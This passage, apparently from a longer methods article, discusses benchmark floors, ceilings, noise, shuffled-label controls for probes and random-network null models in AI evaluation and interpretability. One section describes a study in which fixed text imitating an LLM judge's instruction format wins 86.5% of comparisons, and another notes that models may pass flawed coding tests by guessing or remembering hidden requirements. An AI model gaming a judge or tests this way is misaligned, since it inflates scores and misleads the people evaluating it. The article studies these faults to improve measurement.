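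Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reference solution, several models attempted the question eight times each, and an internal panel made the final judgment. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions. One faulty question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to accept or reject. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The key's answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that drafting and checking can use different software routines on the graphics processor, which produce slightly different numbers. In theory, the rate is exactly 1.

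Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the reference solution, which does not affect scores, so the 27% pass rate does not establish a 27% ceiling.

The scores allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions, seven models gained 8 to 12 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. For GPT-5.2, the gains were 9.95 and 38.04 points. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the altered ones make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the exam. Most of the other models' gains give nearly the same figure. The models had scored 8% to 20% on the original versions of the altered questions. A perfect solver that did no better on them would have scored 76% to 79% on the exam, and less if some of the uncertain questions are also faulty. This estimate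 is rough because a perfect solver might be better at guessing what a garbled question meant.

All seven models do better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole, Grok 4.1 by 14 points. Many of these questions may have been easy all along and passed the filter only because their keys were wrong. Alternatively, the auditors, who could see the models' attempts, may have favoured the models' answers. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, the new ceiling is partly artificial.

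In late 2026, the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 54.8%, well below any of these estimates of the ceiling. The organisers maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting, for when models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" of the original. They have also replaced some easy questions there with harder ones, so the difference between a model's scores on the two versions won't measure only the effect of the errors.

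### Tests that reject working code

In coding benchmarks, automated tests serve as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in a real software project, and the model solves the task if its changes pass tests it can't see. Three engineers vetted each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly.

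OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail missing from the task description. For example, one task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct program that uses any other name fails. Another task has tests for three bugs but a description of only one.

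If those 82 tasks are impossible and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified it as part of a later release of the software. The m × e term covers passes like these, and 31 of them add about six points to the score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

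The replacement benchmark had the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while groups of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

By then the best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than either count seems to allow. This is partly because some broken tasks, 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' count, have tests that are too lax, which raises scores. Even if those tasks aren't counted as broken, the ceiling is only about 77%, so the best model must be passing some tasks that a correct solution should fail. It may be guessing the hidden requirements or remembering them from training, or the audit may have been too strict.

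Audits that start from failures are biased because they find keys that reject right answers but tend to miss keys that accept wrong ones, so nearly every correction raises scores. A random sample, checked by people who see neither the key nor any model's answer, would give a less biased estimate of e. Santhoshkumar's blind listening test comes close to this, though it is small.

### How much a system can score without the skill

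Some respondents with no relevant skill score surprisingly well. The weakest respondent ignores the question and guesses evenly among the options, so it scores high only when there are few options. Even a low guessing floor can matter on a hard test. About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice. If each of these had five options, a guesser would score about 5% on the exam, and the ten lowest scores on the leaderboard are all below 6%.

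A respondent that always gives the most common answer ignores the question too, but it exploits unequal label frequencies, which Cohen's kappa also corrects for. Calling every Tamil pause finished is right 63.08% of the time. One existing detector, with no training on Tamil, scored 65.64%, only 2.56 points above that floor. A score near the floor doesn't always mean that a system has learned nothing. Given a random finished pause and a random unfinished one, this detector would rate the finished one as more likely to be finished 78% of the time. It had useful information but a badly placed threshold.

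The majority floor is also worth computing separately for each kind of case. When the other person had started talking, the best Tamil detector did 2 points worse than always answering "finished". It did 33 to 35 points better on the pauses that make the task hard, where the same speaker continued.

Researchers often try many prompts and report the best result, which gives luck more chances. Gregory Yauney and David Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore set the floor at the expected score of the best of several random guessers. For n questions and t guessers it is

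(1/n) × Σ [1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 1 to n

where F(k − 1) is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than k questions right. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of 10 guessers averages about 58% and the best of 100 about 63%. With 1,000 questions, the best of 10 averages only 52%. A high floor of this kind is a sign that the test is too small for the number of attempts. Yauney and Mimno found that more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary guessing in their experiments did not beat this stricter floor. It may be slightly too strict, since different prompts to the same model tend to produce similar answers and so give luck fewer chances than independent guessers would.

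A stricter floor is the score a model gets when it sees only the options and not the question, much like scoring a reward model without the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur, Abhilasha Ravichander and Rachel Rudinger tested four language models this way on three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The right option may stand out because it is longer or more carefully worded, which is a fault in the test. A model may also infer the question from the options, which takes some knowledge of the subject. A high options-only score is therefore a reason to examine the options, but it doesn't prove that the test is worthless.

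Open-ended benchmarks have no options to guess from, and many use a language model as the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in response to every request in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each response with one from a reference model. The text ignored the requests and imitated the layout of the judge's instructions to confuse the judge. It had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

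This result shows that people can manipulate the judge, but 86.5% would be a poor choice for f in the normalised score. An ordinary fixed reply, such as a polite greeting, would lose almost every comparison. Zheng and colleagues had to design their text to win, so its score measures what a model could get by cheating rather than what an honest model without skill would get.

The simplest test of an agent benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. Many of the simulated customers ask for something that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing always produces. A high do-nothing floor shows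 that the benchmark checks the final state but not whether the agent understood the request. The same review found the opposite fault in OSWorld, a test of computer use. Websites had changed since its release, and the outdated checks underestimated agents' performance by 28% on the Chrome browser tasks. The ceiling of such a benchmark can keep falling as websites change.

### Noise between runs

A floor is the score left when the skill is missing, while noise is how much a score moves when someone repeats the measurement. The vocabulary doesn't help. Santhoshkumar trained the same detector three times with identical settings, got 86.23%, 85.63% and 85.36%, and calls the spread of 0.87 points a reproducibility floor. The majority-answer floor on the same test is 63.08%. (Kelly and colleagues use "reliability floor" for something else again, the level a model reaches consistently.)

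Santhoshkumar treats differences below about one point as noise, which rules out most of the improvements the project tried. That threshold is slightly too low, because the three scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and two single runs would often differ by up to about 1.2 points by chance. The 2.88-point gain from a larger network is well above this range, but the 0.41-point gain from another technique is within it.

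Noise matters most when developers use small models to decide how to train a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks are good enough for such decisions. They define *signal* as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They define *noise* as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few snapshots of its training, again divided by the average. On one set of science questions, a model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 snapshots.

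To test the measure, they used 25 collections of training data and checked how often small models ranked two collections in the same order as larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. Averaging each model's score over its last few snapshots raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks.

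A low ratio often means that every model scores at the floor. On GSM8K, the ratio was only 1.2, and small models ranked pairs of collections correctly 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They could hardly solve any of the problems, so the differences between their scores were mostly luck. Heineman and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, which can improve long before the model gets any answers right. The ratio rose to 7.0 and the share of correct rankings to 77%.

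They also suggest that a low ratio may point to bad questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten are among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, since MMLU has 57 subjects. A low ratio therefore can't replace checking the answer keys.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with a different source of noise, the choice of questions. If a benchmark's n questions are a sample of all those it might have asked, the standard error of an accuracy s is

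√(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 54.8% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of about two points on either side, as on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Results on questions about the same passage, or on four variants of one prompt, tend to be correlated, and Miller found that accounting for this could make the standard error more than three times as large.

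Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose both score about 80% on the same 1,000 questions, and only one is right on 10% of them. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points if the scores are treated as independent, but 1.0 point in the paired comparison.

### Patching the loopholes

Trivial respondents are useful partly as a debugging aid, because maintainers can fix most of these faults once somebody points them out. If maintainers reject empty replies and filter out text that imitates the judge's instructions, the floor drops back to where it should be. Removing a bug this way is better than subtracting its effect from everyone's score.

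But a patch often stops one respondent and leaves the cause in place. If τ-bench rejected empty replies, an agent that apologised and did nothing would still leave the database unchanged. Deleting those tasks would be worse, since turning down a forbidden refund is part of the job. A sturdier repair is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and to give credit only for getting both right. An agent that never acts then scores zero, and so does one that does whatever the customer asks. (Pairing also works against systems that refuse everything.)

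A harder problem is that nobody can list every trivial respondent in advance, so the highest score from one so far is only a lower bound on the floor. Audits can also miss wrong keys, and each one they miss puts the true ceiling below the reported one. An underestimated floor and an overestimated ceiling both make the headroom look larger than it is.

It helps to set a benchmark's floor by withholding information from a model instead of collecting known tricks. Maintainers could train a strong model to score as high as it can without seeing the questions, and it might pick up clues that no person had noticed. They can also keep the old trivial respondents and rerun them after every change to the benchmark, which takes very little work and immediately shows whether fixing one flaw has introduced another.

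## Shuffled labels as a floor for probes and similarity scores

Researchers usually get the floor for a probe, or for a measure of how similar two networks are, by shuffling the data. A benchmark's floor is the score of a respondent that lacks the skill, but probes and similarity measures have no such respondent.

### The permutation test

A *permutation test* turns this idea into a statistical test:

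1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items. Each label stays as common as before, but any remaining link between labels and items is accidental.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including any step that picks the best result, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and count the number b of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data.

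The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + K)

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real order is one of the possible orders. If the labels had nothing to do with the items, the real order would be no more likely than any other to score highest. Because of the added 1, p never reaches zero, and with 99 shuffles it can't fall below 0.01.

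A p-value doesn't measure the strength of a link. With enough items, a probe that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time will score higher than every shuffle of the labels. The average shuffled score is the floor, so it is worth reporting alongside the p-value.

The test is valid only if all orders would be equally likely if there were no link, a condition called *exchangeability*. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to be careful about this condition in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks to predict which of a language model's internal states help it reach the right answer, then tested it on the other 24. The score was the *AUROC*, the probability that a probe rates a random helpful state above a random unhelpful one, so chance is 0.5. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average was 0.71 when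 the training and test tasks involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't.

These averages come from 600 pairs of tasks, but the scores are not independent, because each task appears in 48 pairs. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks and recomputed the difference each time, since shuffling the scores one by one would have made the evidence look stronger than it is. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the original, so p is just below 0.00001.

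This shuffle breaks the link between probe transfer and both the type of reasoning and the answer format. The three arithmetic tasks are the only ones with numeric answers, so the probes may transfer well among them because of the answer format rather than the reasoning. The tiny p-value is consistent with either explanation.

### Two meanings of "random labels"

The simplest shuffled floor for a probe comes from assigning labels at random across items. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used one in a study of language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their probes used a model's activations to predict whether five documents answered a question, failed to answer it or contradicted each other. Across 16 models, the probes were right 69% to 91% of the time. When the labels were shuffled, accuracy averaged 33.2%, with a standard deviation of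 1.3 points.

With three equally common classes, this result is almost inevitable. Random training labels carry no information about the test labels, so no probe, however powerful, can beat chance on average. The spread also matches the expected sampling error, which is about 1.2 points for 1,435 test items.

A shuffled score well above chance would point to a fault in the procedure. For example, the probe might have memorised the random labels of test items that were also in the training set, or the researchers might have picked the best of many layers by its test score. A shuffled score near chance rules out faults like these, but the check can still miss near-duplicates. If the same question appears in both sets in slightly different words, each copy gets its own random label, so the overlap doesn't raise the shuffled score even though it can raise the real one.

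A probe can also pass the shuffled-label test by relying on surface cues. Huq and colleagues conclude from the drop to chance that their probes depend on "meaningful evidence-state labels", but a probe that relied on a shallow cue would drop to chance too. In their dataset, each contradictory set includes the document with the answer and a copy in which only the answer has changed, so two of the five documents are nearly identical. A probe that detected repeated text would find most of these sets without detecting the contradiction.

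Huq and colleagues' text-only baselines are better evidence. A classifier trained on word frequencies scored 35.6%, and an existing model for judging whether one text supports or contradicts another scored 36.9%. But a word-frequency classifier is poorly suited to detecting that two documents are alike. Huq and colleagues also translated the documents for 60 items into another language and back, and two probes still scored 80% and 83%. Translation changes the wording, but the two copies probably still resemble each other. A baseline that measures the overlap between documents would show whether this resemblance explains the probes' scores.

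Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe trained to predict parts of speech may memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "walk" might be an adverb throughout. Because the tags are consistent, a probe can learn them from the training sentences and get the same words right in new sentences. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

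Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe identified 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shuffling labels across items would have reduced both probes to the same chance level and hidden this difference.

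Researchers still build control tasks this way, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the term is now used more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends that every probing study report a control-task baseline. It describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which could mean either procedure. If Huq and colleagues' shuffle counted as a control task, their best probe would have a selectivity of 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.58. That is just its accuracy above chance, and a probe with a huge capacity to memorise would get the same figure. A paper that reports selectivity should therefore state which labels stayed together in the shuffle.

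### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to solve a control task is to memorise the tag for each word and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising lists, but the probe could still be working out the grammar for itself from the context.

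Their alternative is a *control function*, which changes the activations instead of the labels. For example, it can replace the activations for each occurrence of "love" with one fixed vector for the word. The researcher then measures how much information about the real parts of speech is lost. This gives a floor for measuring what context adds, and the task keeps its real labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the control task but replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to count the bits is to train the probe on a small part of the data, use its predictions to encode the labels in the next part, add that part to the training set, and repeat. The labels take more bits to encode when the probe is wrong or uncertain. Random tags take many bits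 because the probe can't predict the tag of a word it hasn't seen. With 16 equally likely tags, each new word takes 4 bits. Real parts of speech take far fewer bits if the activations encode them, because the probe can generalise from words it has seen to words it hasn't.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe that had shown low selectivity. The probe had similar accuracy on the real and control tasks, but the control labels took far more bits to encode. This difference in bits appeared without tuning the probe's size, which can change selectivity a great deal.

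A third objection is that the control score may depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored about 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task. It was the worst probe in the paper by selectivity, although another test there had ranked it best. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the activations can't help with random labels. If the control score depended only on the probe, it would be the same whichever activations the probe read.

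A probe can look up a word's arbitrary tag only if the activations identify the word, so the control task is easier on activations that identify words more clearly. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, and riskier for comparing layers or networks. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate on parts of speech than probes on the first, but more selective. The second layer may represent grammar more cleanly, or it may just contain less information about word identity.

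In some studies, a control task would be uninformative. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations how often a letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words that had not appeared in training. Learning a control task's random labels for the training words would not help a probe predict the labels of the test words, so any probe would score at chance. Datta and colleagues argue that their design already prevents memorisation, and they are right about whole words.

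Language models split long words into pieces, and Datta and colleagues usually took the activations from the last piece. If "kindness" and "darkness" both end in the piece "ness", a probe trained to count the letter s can learn from one word that the other has at least two. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter. A classifier given only a word's length and last piece would therefore provide a more informative floor than a control task.

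### Shuffles that preserve position

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to a cue other than vocabulary: a state's position in the model's reasoning. They had a model write out its reasoning on a question, took its internal state at each step of the text, and inserted that state into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state helpful if the model then answered correctly. States from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

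They trained two kinds of control probe to test this:

- The *origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions instead of words.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, so a probe can still profit from knowing which positions tend to succeed, but from nothing else.

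The table gives the average AUROC across the 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.599 (0.197) |
| Within-position control | 0.552 (0.284) | 0.532 (0.263) |

The within-position control is the better floor for the real score. The origin control measures how well a probe can recognise positions, but recognising them helps it predict the real labels only to the extent that success rates differ between positions. Those rates differ little on average, so a probe that uses only position scores only slightly above chance.

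The gap between a probe's score and its floor varied widely by task. LLaMA's probe scored 0.879 on multi-step arithmetic and 0.877 on counting objects, but the within-position floors were about 0.70 and 0.53. Position could therefore account for about half of the arithmetic probe's lead over chance and less than a tenth of the counting probe's. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen's weakest probe, on questions about causes.

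The within-position shuffle also moves labels between questions. Some questions may be so easy that almost any state leads to the right answer. A probe that identified these questions would beat the control even if it couldn't distinguish helpful from unhelpful states within a single question. Shuffling labels only among states from the same question would give a floor that accounts for this, because each question would keep its own success rate.

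Shuffled labels can also provide a control for interventions. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes to detect, for example, whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They then shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction to see whether the model assigned more blame. A large enough shift in any direction may change a model's answers, so they compared the effect with the effects of equally large shifts along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probe is the closer comparison because it was fitted in the same way and only the labels differ.

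### Similarity scores that grow with the network

Researchers can also compare two networks by checking whether they organise the same items in the same way. The best-known claim from such comparisons is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one network processes images and the other text. Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores that rise with capability.

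Two of the measures work quite differently:

- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), like representational similarity analysis, compares two tables, one per network, of how similar each pair of items is.
- *Mutual nearest neighbours* finds the k items closest to each item in each network, and measures what share of these neighbours the networks have in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the floors of many such scores depend on the size of the networks. But the expected share of common neighbours for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1) whatever their width, where k is the number of neighbours counted for each item and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, this is about 1%.

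CKA's floor rises with a layer's width d, the number of values in its activations. If the activations are pure noise with the same variance in every dimension, the expected score for n items is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. The floor rises because, in many dimensions, each random item resembles itself far more than it resembles any other. Both similarity tables then look alike, with high values on the diagonal and values close to zero elsewhere. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which usually lowers the floor, but it still rises with width.

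Depth inflates scores as well, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 pairs of layers, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384. If the scores of unrelated pairs were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. (Picking the best layer is also a problem for probes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that when probes are perfect at several layers, the "best" one depends only on how the software breaks ties.)

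Correcting each pair of layers separately doesn't solve this. With a 5% threshold, about 819 of the 16,384 unrelated pairs would still pass by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the permutation test to the score that researchers report. For a vision model and a language model, they shuffle which caption belongs to which image, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers, and keep the highest score. Each shuffle has to be the same for every layer, so that neighbouring layers stay as closely related as they were before.

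They then take a high quantile c of the best scores, usually the 95th percentile, and compare it with the best score T on the real data:

calibrated score = (T − c) / (1 − c)

The score is set to zero if T doesn't exceed c. With T = 0.40 and c = 0.25, the score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. A pair of smaller networks with the same T and a c of 0.05 would score 0.37, so equal raw scores can reflect quite different amounts of similarity.

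This normalised score has an unusual floor and ceiling. The floor is a threshold that unrelated networks rarely exceed, rather than their average score, which makes the result slightly conservative. The ceiling is 1, the metric's maximum. Two copies of the same network trained from different random seeds would score lower, so 0.20 doesn't mean that the networks share a fifth of the similarity they could have.

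### What is left of the convergence claims

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure, which tests how well one set of activations fits onto the other after rotation. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

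The results still support the claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other. The models don't increasingly agree on how close those items are, even for near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models that process video.

The evidence against convergence in the overall arrangement is less conclusive. A correlation of 0.45 is a much weaker trend, but it isn't zero. More capable models also tend to be wider, so the floor is highest where the original hypothesis predicts the most similarity, which leaves little room to detect it. Using 100,000 images instead of 1,024 would lower the floor for pure noise with a width of 8,192 from 0.89 to 0.08.

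*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two changes, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that the two networks' trees share.

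After the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. The trend flattened when You and colleagues gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

The conclusion about distances is convincing, but the one about global structure is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two items. At least half of the tree's links therefore join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure would rise even if models agreed only locally. Counting just the remaining links would be a better test.

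Even the agreement on neighbours may be fairly coarse. Shuffling all the captions breaks every link between images and text, so two models could score above this floor just by separating animals from buildings. Shuffling captions only among images of the same topic would keep that coarse agreement in the floor, so a score above it would show that the models agree on something finer.

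## Random networks and random features as a floor for interpretability methods

Researchers can also get a floor from the network instead of the labels. They run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, or randomize part of the method, and check how much it still finds. Such a stand-in is generally called a *null model*, a version of the data or system that lacks the structure being tested but otherwise matches the original as closely as possible.

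In the most famous example of a null model, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides space, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity, passed a threshold of p < 0.001, compared with about eight expected by chance. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25. In a longer version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that about a quarter of the relevant brain-scan articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 made the mistake of omitting this correction.

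### Reading sentiment from a random network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. A simple probe could still use these averages to classify sentences as positive or negative better than chance.

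They then compared the trained BERT with 20 random copies on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random copies, so a trained network can pass this test.

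The comparison to the salmon in the paper's title is imperfect. The salmon's voxels passed the significance threshold by chance, so a statistical correction removed them, but the random BERT's sentiment result is probably not due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the average over a sentence carries a trace of the words in it. A probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews, and more data would make the result stronger.

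The failure to find a difference on sentiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 20 random copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. With a standard correction for testing BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass with fewer than 239 copies. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random copy, as Gröger and colleagues do for similarity scores, would require fewer copies.

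### Choosing what to randomise

Fully random weights are the simplest choice, but Méloux and colleagues also recommend null models that remove less. Each suits a different question:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input | Did training contribute anything to the result? |
| Random weights in some blocks (a network's repeated processing units) | The rest of the trained network | Did those blocks learn something that the result depends on? |
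| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early in training | Did the result appear only later in training? |

The paper's list also includes shuffled labels. Most of these null models take little compute, even for large networks, because they don't require retraining the network, and several need only one extra pass of the data through it.

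The choice of null model can change the conclusion a great deal. One experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. A probe predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for each place name. The null model had random blocks but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that the network looks up for each word before any processing. These embeddings already contained some geographic information, and the probe could still explain about 38% of the variance in location after they passed through the random blocks. The trained blocks did only slightly better, though the difference was clear by the final layers.

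Much of the apparent map was therefore in the vocabulary embeddings. If the null model's embeddings had also been random, it would probably have scored much lower, and a reader might have concluded that the blocks built the whole map.

Rotating the activations is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and score exactly the same as before, which makes the floor as high as the result. But rotation is a good null model for the claim that one particular neuron detects French, because it spreads that neuron's signal over all the others.

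### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find properties nobody has listed in advance. It approximates each activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a *feature*, and z is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than dimensions in x, but only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

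Nobody can review tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers use a language model to score them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The model described a feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. A feature scores highly if its description predicts where it is active.

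Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the random versions scored further below the trained ones. This fits an earlier study in which such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks.

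Another version kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared. Its interpretability scores were close to chance. An untrained network could thus score high if its input was readable, but trained weights did not make up for unreadable input.

Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a handful of words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe. Measuring the range of words directly would help, but it isn't enough on its own. The version with noisy embeddings had a consistently wide range, presumably because its features responded to unrelated words.

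### Does a high floor discredit the method?

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that these features are real. A random network preserves a lot of information about its input, and language already has a sparse structure, since most words appear in few sentences. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. On this view, a feature for the word "bank" is really present in the random network, and the high floor reflects the data rather than a fault in the method.

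This is probably right in many cases, but it defends only some of the claims that people make with these scores. Suppose a developer wants to flag requests about explosives by reading a model's activations. It doesn't matter whether training put the information there, and the floor to beat is the score of a classifier that reads the request itself. But if a researcher wants to show that a model has learned the concept of deception, and a random network scores just as well, the score can't support that claim, whatever the reason for the high floor.

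A fair null model therefore removes what the claim is about and keeps everything else, including easily overlooked details such as the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each set of trained weights. They found that, on several measures, these random networks were closer to the trained Pythia models than the untrained Pythia models were, and they suspect this is because weights change in size during training. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its untrained version could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for a learned concept.

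As with shuffled labels, the random network should also get as many tries at the best layer and settings as the trained one.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made the autoencoder partly random instead. They used three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
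- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move a little, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

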